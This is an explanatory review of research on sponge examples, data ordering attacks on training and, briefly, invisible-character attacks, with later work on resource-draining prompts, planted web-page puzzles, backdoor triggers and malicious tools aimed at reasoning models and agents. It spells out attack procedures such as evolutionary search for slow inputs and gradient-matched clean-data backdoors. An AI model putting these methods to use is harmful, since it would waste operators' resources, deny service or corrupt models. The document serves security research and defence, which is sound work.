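# Sponge Examples, Data Ordering Attacks and Bad Characters: three attacks on machine learning by Nicolas Papernot, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and co-authors

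## Attacks on machine learning before 2020, and the authors of the three papers

Adversarial machine learning studies how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Cambridge, Toronto and a few other places published three papers on attacks that the field had largely overlooked. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes inputs that make models run slowly and use more power. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) shows how to disrupt training by changing only the order of the data. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) shows how to fool language systems with text that looks normal on the screen. Ilia Shumailov, Nicolas Papernot and Ross Anderson co-wrote all three papers.

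### Training and use

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The formula is divided into layers, and each layer uses its own parameters to weight the numbers from the previous layer and compute a new set.

*SoK*, a 2016 survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, uses a malware detector as an example. To train one, developers collect programs already marked as malicious or benign and turn each into a list of numbers. The untrained neural network might give a malicious program a 30 percent chance of being malicious. A loss function measures this error as a number, which is larger for worse errors. The gradient of the loss indicates whether increasing each parameter slightly would raise or lower the loss. The training software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then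 repeats the process with other programs.

In practice the software draws the examples at random in small batches and makes many passes, called epochs, over the whole collection. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and "stochastic" refers to the random draw.

After training, the parameters stay fixed. A user gives the detector a program that was not in the collection, and the network computes how likely the program is to be malicious. Researchers call this phase inference, or test time.

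Machine learning relies on the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those it was trained on. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to someone deliberately breaking that assumption, either during training or in use. They also point out that accuracy is an average. A model can score very well on a test and still be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

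### Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph, and the other contains a small, precisely calculated disturbance that makes a neural network classify it as a yield sign.

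An attacker can find such a disturbance by turning the machinery of training around. Training holds the data still and changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker holds the parameters still and changes the input to increase it. In the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and co-authors introduced, this takes a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. Every pixel's value changes by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. According to the 2016 survey, a model close to the best of its day misclassified 89.4 percent of images altered this way from a standard set of handwritten digits.

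In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the finished model misbehaves. One example in the survey is a simple detector of unusual network traffic, which raises an alarm when traffic is too far from the average of recent data. The detector keeps learning from what it observes, so an attacker can feed it points that gradually move the average towards the traffic of a planned attack. Other researchers had attacked the training labels. Flipping about 40 percent of them at random was enough to degrade one common type of two-class model, and choosing the labels more carefully reduced that to 30 percent.

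Those are large shares of a dataset, but the theoretical limit on what a learner can tolerate is much lower. A learner can keep its error rate within ε only if an attacker who can alter training samples at will controls no more than a fraction ε/(1+ε) of them. For 90 percent accuracy, that limit is about 9 percent.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. In the ordering paper's example, an adversary puts a red pixel above every tank in a set of training images. The network learns to connect the pixel with the label "tank", and then labels other objects as tanks when they appear under a red pixel. In this classical form, the attacker has to plant the association first and present the trigger later.

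Both kinds of training attack normally involved tampering with the data. Shumailov and colleagues say it was commonly believed that poisoning a deep network required malicious changes to the data or labels. A defender who believed this could check that every item in the dataset was genuine and conclude that the model was safe.

### What the attacker can see

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. For the attacks above, the most important distinction is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker can see the model's structure and parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient in the formula directly. Attackers can sometimes get this access because companies put compressed models on phones, where a patient engineer can recover them. A black-box attacker cannot see the structure or parameters. Some black-box attackers can send the model as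 many queries as they like and study the answers, while others get no feedback at all.

Papernot made his name partly by showing how little protection the closed box gives. The black-box paper of 2016, which reached a conference in April 2017, assumes an attacker who has no knowledge of the model, no large training set, and no access to anything except the label that the model assigns to each input. The attack goes like this:

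1. The attacker collects a very small set of plausible inputs. For a model that reads handwritten digits, ten images of each digit will do.
2. The attacker sends these to the target model and records the labels.
3. With these labelled inputs the attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in that guesses how the target behaves.
4. The attacker works out in which directions the surrogate's output changes around each input, moves a small step that way and so obtains new inputs. The set doubles, and the attacker returns to the target for the new labels.
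5. After a few rounds the attacker crafts adversarial examples against the surrogate, whose parameters are in plain view, and sends them to the target.

When the researchers used random noise for the queries in the fourth step, the surrogate failed to learn. The surrogate only has to draw its boundaries between classes in roughly the same places as the target, which is a narrower aim than copying it.

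The last step works because of transfer, which means that an attack made for one model also succeeds against another. Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on models hosted by three commercial services. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24 percent of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19 percent and Google's 88.94 percent. The services had trained these models for the researchers' own accounts, so the attack did not target a product that customers relied on. But the researchers got access only after training and did not know the models' internals, which makes this a fair test of the claim. The surrogate need not be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to several other learning techniques, and reported that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every technique in the study except decision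 trees.

### The neglected part of the security triad

Computer security traditionally classifies the harm an attacker can do as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In machine learning, confidentiality means keeping secrets such as the model's parameters or the fact that a certain patient's record was in the training data. Integrity means that a system gives the results it should, and availability means that it responds in time and at an acceptable cost.

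Research up to 2020 dealt mostly with confidentiality and integrity. The stop sign, the drifting traffic detector and the red pixel all produce wrong answers. In the 2016 survey, the table of attacks on finished models has columns for integrity and privacy, but none for availability. The survey does list speed and denial of service among the things an availability attacker might go after, and it describes pictures that force self-driving cars to stop and so block a highway. But in that example the damage comes from a wrong answer, and the car's computer runs at its normal speed.

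In October 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft classification of attacks on machine learning, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). *Sponge Examples* remarks that the draft "touches upon availability, but does not provide any examples of attacks". The remark is fair, as Tabassi and co-authors divide integrity violations into four types but do not divide availability violations. The gap is odd because their definition of availability violations already mentions reduced inference speed and denial of service.

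The draft and the survey are not fully independent evidence, because one of the draft's five primary sources is a 2018 work by Papernot. But Tabassi and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen survey papers and found no availability attack to include in their scheme.

How new availability attacks on machine learning were in 2020 depends on whether poisoning counts as one. Shumailov and colleagues concede in the sponge paper that poisoning "can perhaps be seen as an availability attack" when it stops a model from training or lowers its accuracy, and they cite such an attack on industrial control systems. The 2016 survey classifies the poisoning of support vector machines, an older type of classifier, as an integrity attack, while NIST (2025), in its classification of March 2025, lists poisoning of these classifiers among availability attacks. It is safest to credit the sponge paper only with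 what it claims "to our knowledge", which is the first denial-of-service attack against the machine-learning component itself. This narrow claim has held up well enough for NIST to give energy-latency attacks, the term in the sponge paper's subtitle, their own entry.

"Data Ordering Attacks" explicitly defines availability as the rate at which a model trains, whereas most of the literature uses the term for how well a finished system serves its users. Its results on availability are therefore hard to compare with those in "Sponge Examples".

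### The authors

Shumailov is the first author of the sponge and ordering papers, and Nicholas Boucher of *Bad Characters*. Papernot co-authored all three papers and is listed fourth of six authors on the sponge paper, fifth of seven on the ordering paper and last of four on *Bad Characters*. It would be wrong to credit him alone with the attacks or the papers' joint statements.

Shumailov took his doctorate at Cambridge and was a postdoctoral fellow in CleverHans, Papernot's research group in Toronto. He later became a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and by October 2025 he had left to run his own security company, according to the notice for his Cambridge talk *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (Shumailov, 2025).

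Anderson, whose career began much earlier, worked in aviation and banking before he returned to Cambridge in 1992 for a doctorate on cryptographic protocols. He became Professor of Security Engineering there in 2003 and also held a chair at Edinburgh. He died unexpectedly at home on 28 March 2024, aged 67 (Beresford, 2024). Computer Weekly remembered him in its *Obituary* as much for his campaigns for privacy and digital rights as for his research.

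Papernot wrote his doctoral thesis at Pennsylvania State University on the attack surface of machine-learning systems, according to the University of Toronto. He is now a faculty member of the Vector Institute and an associate professor at Toronto, with posts in engineering, computer science and law. His group's page lists him as co-director of the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and as holder of an international chair at the French institute Inria from 2025 to 2027.

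Papernot gave his own view of threat models in a keynote in October 2018, which he wrote up alone as *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018). Adapting the economist Charles Goodhart's saying about measures and targets, he writes that "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable". He argues that developers expect correct answers on inputs that nobody has checked.

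He thinks keeping the model secret helps little, because an insider may leak it, someone may reverse-engineer a device that contains it, and failing that, the attacker can train a surrogate. He also complains that the field's focus on images had shaped its definitions. Researchers limited the attacker by the numerical size of the change to the pixels, a measure that makes little sense outside images. And because images are easy to alter, researchers had stopped asking what resources an attacker needs.

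In the keynote, Papernot holds that a model can be only as secure as the system that hosts it, and that availability makes sense only for a whole system. He and his co-authors had already made the second point in 2016, when they called availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". The sponge paper is consistent with this, since a model takes time and energy only when hardware runs it. But the keynote contains no attack on running time or energy use, and nothing about the order of training data or the encoding of text, so it can't fairly be called a forecast of the three papers.

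In the sponge attack, the adversary sends a trained model an input of ordinary size that takes far more computation than usual to process. In *Bad Characters*, the adversary sends text whose underlying character codes differ from what a reader would expect. Both attacks work through the model's input, as the altered stop sign did. Only the data ordering attack leaves every data point unchanged. The adversary controls the order in which the model is trained on genuine examples and, in one variant, how often each example is used, if at all.

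## Sponge examples: inputs that make a model slow and power-hungry

A translation system can take many times as much time and electricity to process one 50-character sentence as another. Shumailov and colleagues call this difference the energy gap. A sponge example is an input that an attacker has searched for because it takes so much time and electricity to process. The attacker doesn't need to send more requests than other users, or longer ones, and doesn't care what answer comes back.

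The energy a network uses in one run depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the hardware performs and how often it fetches numbers from memory. Fetching takes much more energy. In the simulated chip the researchers used, reading one number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules, while multiplying two numbers takes 3.7. Engineers have found many ways to avoid both kinds of work on typical inputs, and an attacker looks for inputs on which those methods fail.

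### Where the extra cost comes from

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens using a fixed dictionary of common words and fragments. A common word is one token, while a rare word is split into several. The paper's example is "athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten, which has 16 letters and becomes 4 tokens. A single typing error raises that to 7. If the attacker replaces every second letter with a slash, all 16 characters become separate tokens, so the model has four times as many tokens to process for text of the same length.

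The output matters at least as much. A translation model produces one token at a time, and each new token requires another run that takes in the whole input and everything produced so far. The work grows roughly in proportion to

l_in × l_out × e_in × e_out

where l_in and l_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and e_in and e_out are the sizes of the lists of numbers that represent each token. Doubling both token counts therefore quadruples the work. Shumailov and colleagues count all four quantities among those an attacker can manipulate, but developers normally choose the list sizes before training, so in practice the attacker works on the token counts. The model stops only when it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence. An input that delays this token can cost far more than bad spelling alone.

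An attacker has less scope to increase the work an image model does, because most systems crop or scale every picture to one size before processing it. But the number of zeros inside the network still varies from picture to picture. Many networks apply the function ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. Some chips skip multiplications by zero and compress the zeros when they move data to and from memory, so a picture that produces fewer zeros makes these chips do more work.

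A white-box attacker can search for such a picture by adjusting the pixels to maximise

Σ ‖a_l‖₂

Here a_l is the list of activations, the numbers that layer l produces, and ‖a_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The attacker searches for an input that increases the total of ‖a_l‖₂ over all layers. This is similar to searching for an adversarial example, but with a different quantity to increase. The chip's savings depend only on how many activations are zero, but the attacker uses ‖a_l‖₂ because gradient methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count changes in whole steps.

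### Three attackers and an evolutionary search

The paper considers three attackers, one with white-box access and two with black-box access. The interactive black-box attacker can send unlimited queries and measure the time or energy each one takes. The blind attacker cannot do this, and has to send sponge examples from another model and hope they transfer.

Gradients are awkward for text, since there is no such thing as a slightly larger letter. The researchers used an evolutionary search instead:

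1. Generate a pool of random strings. The main experiments used 1,000.
2. Score each string by its cost. The white-box attacker estimates the number of operations, and the black-box attacker measures time or energy.
3. Keep the most expensive tenth as parents.
4. Join the left part of one parent to the right part of another, sometimes swap the two parts, and change some words at random.
5. Score the new pool and repeat, for up to 1,000 rounds.

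The search also works on images, where each child takes some pixels from one parent and the rest from the other. The researchers found that energy gave a steadier signal than time, which depends on the state of the hardware. Even so, strings that the search selected for slowness on a graphics processor (GPU) also raised the simulated chip's energy use.

### What the experiments found

The table shows GPU energy use in the white-box text experiments, as a multiple of the energy needed to process normal text of the same size.

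| Task | Input size | Random strings | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 15 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| English to German, 2016 task | 15 | 1.6 | 27.8 |
| English to German, 2018 task | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| English to Russian, 2019 task | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 |

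No single multiplier describes these results. The summary of the 2020 preprint reported increases of 10 to 200 times, a range people still cite. But Shumailov and colleagues revised the paper in May 2021, and the new version reports increases of about 30 times for language models.

The column for random strings shows that they have half the effect of sponge examples on WSC but almost none on the German translation tasks. This is probably because the WSC model only classifies text, so an attacker can exploit only bad tokenisation, and random strings already tokenise badly. A translation model also writes text, and an attacker has to search for inputs that make it write too much.

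Blind attacks were much weaker. The researchers sent sponge examples from the 2016 English-German model to three other translation models. Time and energy rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to 43 for white-box sponge examples on the original model. On the GPU, energy use was 2.8 times normal for the French model, 1.8 times for the other German model and 2.7 times for the Russian model. These figures are close to those for random strings in the table. The two sets come from separate runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a blind attacker gains little over sending random strings.

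On vision models, the best attack increased the simulated chip's energy use by only 1 to 3 percent. There was little room for a larger increase because normal photographs already make 86.9 percent of the internal numbers non-zero in ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The sponge images raised this to 89.6 percent, and the theoretical maximum is 98.1 percent. On GPUs, the differences were too small to observe reliably.

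Absolute measurements also vary between machines. In some black-box runs, energy and latency differed by up to a factor of 10 between two similarly configured servers.

### The attack on Microsoft's translator

The researchers also tested Microsoft Azure's translator, a commercial service, without knowing its architecture, its training data or whether it stored earlier answers. They ran 50 rounds of search with a pool of 500 strings, each 50 characters long, and scored each string only by how long the reply took. They repeated the search four times in a row, and each time it found inputs that took far longer than normal. Normal text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge examples took about 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long.

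The translator's replies ran to thousands of characters, which suggests that output length was the main cause of the delay. The translator gave these outputs confidence scores above 0.9, so a check for low confidence would not have caught the attack. Strings that had worked well sometimes lost their effect in later rounds. The researchers suspected that Azure was storing earlier translations and returning them almost instantly.

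The factor of 6,000 covers only response time, and it compares the slowest replies with an average. Shumailov and colleagues could not measure Azure's energy use but inferred that it had probably also risen by a factor in the thousands. Later papers do not always make this distinction. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), for instance, cites the 6,000 as an increase in both energy and latency.

The study of Azure took about 200,000 queries. The researchers paid for them, sent them one at a time and worked during the data centre's night, when cooling is easier and power is cheaper. They kept each query to 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000. They then reported the weakness to Microsoft and shared a draft of the paper. Together with Microsoft, they got sponge examples into the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, a US research organisation.

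### How far a cut-off helps

Limits on the number of requests do not stop this attack, because each request takes more time or energy. Shumailov and colleagues propose a cut-off. Before releasing a model, the developer measures how much time or energy normal inputs take and chooses a threshold. If a query exceeds the threshold, the system stops processing it and returns an error message.

This limits the resources one query can use. Combined with a limit on the number of queries, it also caps what one account can consume. But an attacker can stay just below the threshold, and some honest users will exceed it, because text full of technical terms or typing errors also splits into many tokens. The sponge paper does not report how many legitimate requests a given threshold would block.

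Some later figures for reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before they answer, suggest that the overlap can be large. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason at great length. Across ten models, the best version drew an average of 18,759 tokens per reply, compared with 11,926 for problems from a school mathematics competition and 1,158 for simple factual questions. A limit strict enough to stop most of the attack would also cut off many replies to hard mathematics problems.

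A looser limit still allows most of the damage. Liu and colleagues simulated a service that capped replies at about 32,000 tokens and received 10 percent of its traffic from attackers. The attackers' requests took 64.3 percent of the computing time, and the service handled roughly half as many legitimate requests as before. A malicious request therefore used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

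A cut-off does not adequately protect a real-time system. If it stops a car's vision model before the model has located a pedestrian, the car still lacks the information it needs to avoid them. Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing such systems for the worst case, with a fallback such as slowing to a stop in the lane and alerting the driver. This is sensible, but an attacker could still trigger the fallback to stop the car.

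### Later attacks that use the same mechanism

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack into training. The attacker interferes with a few of the model's updates, which is possible when a company outsources training or combines updates from many participants. The finished model uses more energy on every input, and the attacker never has to send it anything. Cinà and colleagues report that this can almost cancel the benefit of chips built to save energy, and that cleaning a poisoned model may be too expensive for most users. A developer who sets the cut-off by measuring normal inputs on a poisoned model will set it too high.

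*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) examined how uniform surfaces in a picture affect the share of non-zero activations. The findings led to simpler attacks on image models that work about as well as the original search and need a fraction of the computing time, though the original gain on these models was only a few percent.

Spiking neural networks may be a more natural target. Their units send signals only when they fire, so energy use depends directly on activity. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) develops both input-specific and universal attacks on them, and converts the results into energy use on Loihi, a chip designed for such networks. It also describes SkipSponge, which changes a trained model's parameters directly, without retraining.

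All of these attacks increase activity inside the network, as the original sponge images did.

### Reasoning models and agents

Attacks on reasoning models build on the sponge paper's examples for translators, which made a model generate more tokens, but they don't depend on strange spelling or on zeros in the model's activations. The 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* notes that reasoning models may produce long, repetitive working even for 2+3. An attacker can make this problem worse.

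The methods differ mainly in what the attacker has to control. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) lengthens the reasoning three to nine times with only ten chosen tokens. *Inducing Overthink* is closest to the sponge paper's method, using an evolutionary search against black-box models. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) plants a backdoor that makes the model generate text endlessly. This resembles sponge poisoning, except that it takes effect only when the attacker activates the trigger.

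*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no contact with the target system. The attacker hides a puzzle in a web page or document that the system may consult. In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally uses 384 tokens before replying that nobody has. With a puzzle hidden in an article it consulted, it used 10,624 and still answered correctly. The user sees nothing wrong, and whoever runs the application pays for the hidden reasoning. On one standard set of questions, the number of reasoning tokens rose by a factor of up to 46.

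Models can use more tokens on puzzles that people find easier. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep checking and starting again.

These attacks are hard to rank by strength because each team tests its rivals in its own setup. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, *ReasoningBomb* increased reasoning by a factor of only 1.12, compared with 14.6 for their own method. Liu and colleagues found that a method that hides puzzles in documents led to less than half as many tokens as their own.

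Liu and colleagues also identify a problem that affects the sponge paper's black-box search. If the attacker scores candidates by waiting for the reply, every improvement slows the search. In their test, the wait grew from 23 to 191 seconds over seven increasingly strong prompts. They avoided the wait by training a small network to predict the reply's length in about 0.2 milliseconds per prompt.

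The sponge paper discussed the danger to real-time systems but did not test it on a vehicle. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) makes that danger more concrete by targeting robots controlled by models that process both images and text. The attacker places text in the scene. Arbitrary text does not reliably work, but text that combines a numerical scenario, an ethical conflict and instructions about how to reason and format the answer slows the model substantially.

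Attacks can also target agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software. *Clawdrain* (2026) points out that attacks on single replies miss the resource use that builds up as an agent and its tools interact. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool keeps the agent making further calls. This raised energy use by about 100 to 560 times, in one case from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. Limiting the length of each reply does little to prevent this, because the agent can take another turn.

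A tool can keep an agent running even when its output is accurate. *OverServe* (2026) tested a tool that correctly reported the status of background updates. When nothing was changing, the agent made 5 calls, one of them to check the status. When updates kept arriving, it made 40 calls, including 36 status checks, and reached its 40-turn limit in every run. These agent attacks share only their goal with sponge examples. They exploit the agent's decision to keep going, and no single step has to use an unusual amount of computation.

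### How official lists classify the threat

The European Union's cybersecurity agency included denial of service by "a sponge example" in a 2021 report, according to the cross-references in *Denial of AI service*. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Attacking the Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) that the attack was "definitely" a new threat vector.

The lists disagree about what kind of harm sponge examples cause. In a presentation, Vassilev, first author of NIST's 2025 classification, describes the attacker's goal as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, which is close to how the sponge paper describes it. MITRE emphasizes financial cost more. Its *Resource-Intensive Queries* entry covers both sponge examples and prompts that require complex reasoning, and belongs to a broader category, *Cost Harvesting*, which also includes attacks through agents. A separate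 MITRE entry, *Denial of AI Service*, covers attempts to degrade or shut down a service and also mentions inputs that cause useless computation.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks security risks for developers, uses a still wider category, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry cites the sponge paper but also covers floods of ordinary requests and the copying of models through repeated queries. Its recommended defences include quotas and time limits. The category rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem, so the new rank does not show that sponge attacks have become more common.

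## Data ordering attacks: spoiling training with clean data

Shumailov and colleagues report that an attacker who controls the order of genuine training examples can ruin a model's accuracy and in some cases plant a backdoor.

### Why the order matters

At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of one batch, often 32 to 128 examples, and moves the parameters slightly against that average. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 32 takes 1,563 steps.

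The gradient of a single batch can differ greatly from the gradient of the whole dataset. If the software draws batches at random, these differences tend to average out. According to the ordering paper, developers rarely test or enforce this randomness.

Let θ₁ be the parameters at the start of an epoch, η the step size, N the number of batches and Lⱼ the loss on the j-th batch. After one epoch the parameters are

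θ_{N+1} = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + O(N³η³)

The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch j with every earlier batch k. Batch k has already moved the parameters, and the second derivative ∇∇Lⱼ gives the effect of that move on the gradient of batch j. If two batches swap places, the second sum changes.

A one-parameter model trained on two batches is enough to show that order matters. The parameter θ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the batch losses are (θ−1)²/2 and 2(θ+1)². Their gradients are θ−1 and 4(θ+1).

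- If the first loss comes first, its gradient at 0 is −1, so θ moves to 0.1. The second gradient is then 4.4, and θ ends at −0.34.
- If the second loss comes first, its gradient at 0 is 4, so θ moves to −0.4. The other gradient is then −1.4, and θ ends at −0.26.

The first-order term gives −0.3 in both cases, and the order-dependent term subtracts or adds 0.04. With a step size of 0.01, the two results would differ by only 0.0008. But an epoch of 1,563 batches contains more than a million pairs, and an attacker can try to order the batches so that the pairs' contributions add up.

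The expansion explains why order matters, but it can't predict the damage in the paper's experiments because it is accurate only when N times η is small. The main CIFAR-10 runs used a step size of 0.1 and Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each step.

The effect doesn't require a large network. The researchers also fitted a straight line, which has two parameters, to noisy data. With one example per batch, sorted by error, the parameters kept oscillating around the correct values, but they converged with batches of four when the attacker could rearrange only whole batches.

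### How the attacker chooses an order

The black-box attacker in this paper knows nothing about the dataset in advance, but does control everything that passes from the data store to the model. The attack has three steps:

1. During the first epoch, the malicious code passes each batch on unchanged, keeps a copy and trains a surrogate model on it.
2. From the second epoch on, it computes the surrogate's loss on every stored batch or example and sorts them by loss.
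3. It delivers the data in the chosen order and goes on training the surrogate. It still requests new batches, as normal training would, and throws them away.

Maximising the order-dependent term directly would take a lot of computation. The attacker can use the loss instead, which takes less, because examples with large errors usually have large gradients, although Shumailov and colleagues concede that this may not hold for every model. The surrogate model can be much weaker than its target. LeNet-5, a small early image network, worked as the surrogate in an attack on the far larger ResNet-18.

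The researchers tried four orders. One runs from low loss to high, and another from high to low. The other two alternate between the low-loss and high-loss halves of the sorted list, one from the ends inward and the other from the middle outward.

In batch reordering, the attacker changes the order of the batches but not their contents. In reshuffling, the attacker moves examples between batches, but each example still appears once per epoch. In replacement, some examples can appear repeatedly and others never.

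Reshuffling gives the attacker more to work with. The average over a random batch of 32 varies about 5.7 times less than the gradients of single examples, because a batch mixes easy and hard cases. Sorting single examples produces batches that are all easy or all hard. For a simplified one-parameter model with normally distributed gradients, the paper proves that sorting increases the expected order-dependent term whenever

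σ/μ ≥ √π (M/m − 1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and m and M are the lower and upper bounds on the second derivative. Reordering and reshuffling have the same μ, but reshuffling has a larger σ.

### What happened to accuracy

The table shows test accuracy in percent for batches of 32. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, and AGNews has news articles sorted by topic. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four orders.

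| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, batches stored in the first epoch | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, new batches every epoch | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling, examples stored in the first epoch | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Reshuffling, new examples every epoch | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

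These figures come from the best epoch of each run. When the attacker reshuffled stored CIFAR-10 examples, the best epoch was the first, before the attack began. In almost every later epoch, the model did about as well as random guessing. The paper says the same of the CIFAR-100 runs, but that claim is hard to reconcile with their training accuracy of up to 99.9 percent.

The third row changes how the second should be interpreted. Training software normally applies new random crops and rotations to the CIFAR images in each epoch, which makes them harder to memorise. An attacker who replays stored batches repeats the same crops and rotations. When the attacker worked with new batches every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, at any batch size.

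Most of the 12-point loss on CIFAR-10 therefore probably comes from the replay rather than the order. The models in the second row had a training accuracy above 99 percent on CIFAR-10, a sign of memorisation. There was almost no loss on AGNews, which has no crops to freeze. Replaying the stored batches in random order would separate the two effects, but the results table doesn't include such a run.

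Reshuffling depends less on the replay. It still ruined training on CIFAR-10 when every epoch used new data. On CIFAR-100 it did much less damage at a batch size of 32, but at 128 accuracy fell to 17 percent or less. These results all come from single runs, and the standard deviation is 1 to 3 points for images and about 15 for text.

In the availability experiments, the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch, and the other epochs used random order. Sorting whole batches from low to high loss in that one epoch still reduced accuracy at epoch 100 by 3 percent. The worst case was an epoch in which each batch contained images of a single class.

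### Backdoors from clean data

To plant a backdoor, the ordering attacker computes the gradient of a poisoned batch, which contains triggers and false labels. The attacker then looks for genuine images whose average gradient is close to it and trains the model on those instead of the poisoned batch. SGD uses only the average gradient, so the parameters move roughly as they would have on the poisoned batch.

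For a poisoned batch X̂, the attacker tries to minimise

‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖²

over batches X of genuine data. Finding the best batch is computationally intractable, so the researchers drew 300 batches at random and kept the closest. Up to 30 percent of each attack batch was ordinary data, which kept the model learning its real task. This is a form of replacement, so a record of how often the model saw each example might expose it.

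The paper's theory requires the gradients of genuine data to vary in every direction. In the paper's counterexample, every available gradient has the form (x, 2x), so no choice of data produces one close to (1, 1). A network with millions of parameters and 50,000 training images can't strictly meet the requirement, because 50,000 gradients can't cover millions of directions. The case for the attack therefore depends on the experiments, in which a rough match was often good enough.

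The table shows the percentage of test images containing the trigger that VGG16, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Altered images and labels | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Clean data, flag-like trigger, white-box | 91 | 77 | 69 |
| Clean data, flag-like trigger, black-box | 56 | 49 | 68 |
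| Clean data, nine white lines, white-box | 34 | 25 | 22 |
| Clean data, nine white lines, black-box | 18 | 17 | 16 |

The figures in the paper's summary are 91 ± 13 percent for the white-box attack and 68 ± 19 percent for the black-box attack, with ± showing the standard deviation across target classes. These figures come from different batch sizes, and at a batch size of 32 the black-box attack reached only 56 percent. The flag-like pattern spans the whole picture, so it is much easier to notice than a red pixel. The white lines, which change the image as much as the flag-like pattern does, barely worked for the black-box attacker.

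Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to normal, at 78 to 83 percent. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five attack batches, though the paper gives inconsistent figures (10, 80 and 90) for the number of attack batches in the final phase. The method also works on text. With 50 commas as the trigger and batches of 32, the success rate was 69 percent white-box and 58 percent black-box, compared with 16 percent without an attack. With batches of 128, the success rate was 5 percent or less.

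### Could the attacker simply change the data?

A February 2023 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, objected that anyone with the access to reorder the data should be able to change it too, so the restriction to clean data seemed unimportant.

Shumailov and colleagues list several places where malicious code could change the order of the training data: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the sampling software, the manager of distributed storage, and the code that fetches data in advance. In a large project, different parties may control these components. An attacker who controls the sampling software might be able to choose examples but not edit them.

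An attacker who controls the disk could probably both alter the data and reorder it, but reordering is harder to detect. A developer can find altered examples by comparing each one with a trusted copy, but this check doesn't detect a change in order. The advantage depends on developers checking examples as they reach the model, because if they check only the disk, an attacker could alter the data after it leaves the disk without being detected.

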